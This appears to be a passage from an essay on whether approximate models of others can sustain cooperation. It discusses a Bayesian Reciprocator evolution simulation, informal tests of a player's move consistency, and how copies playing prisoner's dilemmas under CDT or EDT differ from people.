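Computer simulations can show whether rough models could sustain cooperation, since the designer knows exactly what each agent believes and values. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. It observes what others do and infers what they value. If B is its probability that another agent is also a Bayesian Reciprocator, it tries to maximise:

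its own payoff + B × the other agent's payoff

With the standard payoffs, the agent should cooperate if B is above 1/2. An EDT player who might be facing a copy has the same threshold, but only because it expects to gain from the copy's matching choice. The Bayesian Reciprocator values the other agent's gain for its own sake because it believes the two are similar, and it would help an agent of its own kind even if that agent had no choice to make.

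A Bayesian Reciprocator starts with a probability of 0.5 that the other agent is also a Bayesian Reciprocator, and divides the rest among other types, such as selfish agents and agents that are always altruistic. Suppose Alice refuses to help Bob. Bob will probably conclude that she is selfish. But if Bob had just refused to help Alice, she might be a Bayesian Reciprocator responding to his refusal. To tell these cases apart, Bob has to consider what Alice believes about him, which could lead to an endless regress. The agents avoid this by assuming that they have both seen the same events. Bob can then work out Alice's beliefs by asking what an outside observer of those events would believe.

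Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated evolution in populations of ten agents, where agents with higher payoffs tended to spread. Every game had different payoffs, with an average benefit of 5 and an average cost of 1. Bayesian Reciprocators did best when each pair played at least three games, and selfish agents did best when pairs played fewer. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bayesian Reciprocators also did better than tit for tat and other simple strategies under most of the conditions tested.

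The researchers then added two kinds of error. In the first, agents sometimes took a random action instead of the one they intended. With nine games per pair, Bayesian Reciprocators still did better than selfish agents as long as this happened less than 30% of the time. In the second, agents sometimes misperceived what someone had done. When each pair met only once but everyone could watch every game, selfish agents took over once the misperception rate reached 7.5%, but cooperation survived even when agents took random actions more than 20% of the time.

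The difference between random actions and misperceived ones resembles the difference between shared and independent errors in copies. When an agent acts at random, everyone sees the same action, so their beliefs still agree. When one agent misperceives an action, its beliefs differ from everyone else's, but all the agents still assume they saw the same thing. An approximate model may therefore do more harm when the agents' errors differ than when their errors are large but shared.

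The simulations show that agents can cooperate without knowing exactly how others think. But the agents have a complete list of the types they might meet, so their beliefs have a grain of truth, which people's beliefs may lack. Cooperation also depended on agents meeting repeatedly or observing one another. When each pair met only once and other agents rarely saw what happened, selfish agents did best. The model therefore explains cooperation among acquaintances better than cooperation between strangers in a single anonymous game.

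### How people differ from copies

Two people are much less alike than two copies of an agent, and even one person may choose differently at different times. Five years after playing a set of Othello games in 2015, a player chose a move in each of 144 positions from those games without looking at the original moves. They chose the same move 57% of the time, and in 76% of positions the original move was among those they now considered plausible. A chess player who tried something similar with games from the previous month matched 10 of 25 moves.

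These are informal tests of one person each, and 57% is not an estimate of Δ. Most positions in Othello have several legal moves, so random choices would match less often than in a game with two moves, but some choices may have matched because one move was clearly best. A short argument about a prisoner's dilemma may also lead to a more stable answer than a complicated board position. Still, the tests illustrate that a shared memory, body and character can do little to guarantee the same choice.

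Copies may need to model each other less than people do, because they are more alike. A person who meets a stranger has to judge whether the stranger is kind, reasons similarly and can be trusted. An agent that knows it faces an exact copy doesn't have to work out any of this.

In other ways, people have an advantage over copies, because they can draw on shared institutions, mutual acquaintances and the custom of keeping promises. Two copies in a one-shot game cannot exchange promises and may have no reputation to protect.

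A shared history may also improve people's models of each other. *Predicting Altruistic Behavior and Assessing Homophily* (Vernarelli, 2016) found that members of a college social organisation could predict one another's altruism, depending on how close they were. But Simpson, Brashears and colleagues (2014) argued that we should not expect friends to have accurate insight into each other's dispositions, because in repeated interactions people mostly respond to how others treat them. If so, a long history might help people cooperate even if they learn little from it about what a friend would do in a single anonymous game.

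Copies share everything they learned before they were copied, including any norms or habits, but they don't necessarily care about each other. A selfish agent's copy is also selfish, so neither values the other's points. People who are kind to strangers might therefore cooperate in a game where two selfish copies following CDT would both defect.

### Who could accept the reply

Human cooperation shows that cooperation does not always require an exact model. Agents with very poor models of themselves and others can cooperate if they are kind, expect to meet again, or have learned a norm of cooperation.

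If the agents are self-interested and play only once, there is good reason to reject the argument from human cooperation. Most of the human evidence involves kindness, promises or the chance of future interaction, and people sometimes cooperate when they can't predict each other at all. Experiments on communication come closest to showing that approximate models are enough for such agents, but the participants seem to have wanted to cooperate with others who would cooperate.

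The evidence about people gives a committed CDT player no reason to cooperate with a copy. An EDT player doesn't need that evidence when facing an exact copy. When facing a near-copy, an EDT player would need an estimate of Δ, which the rate of human cooperation doesn't provide.
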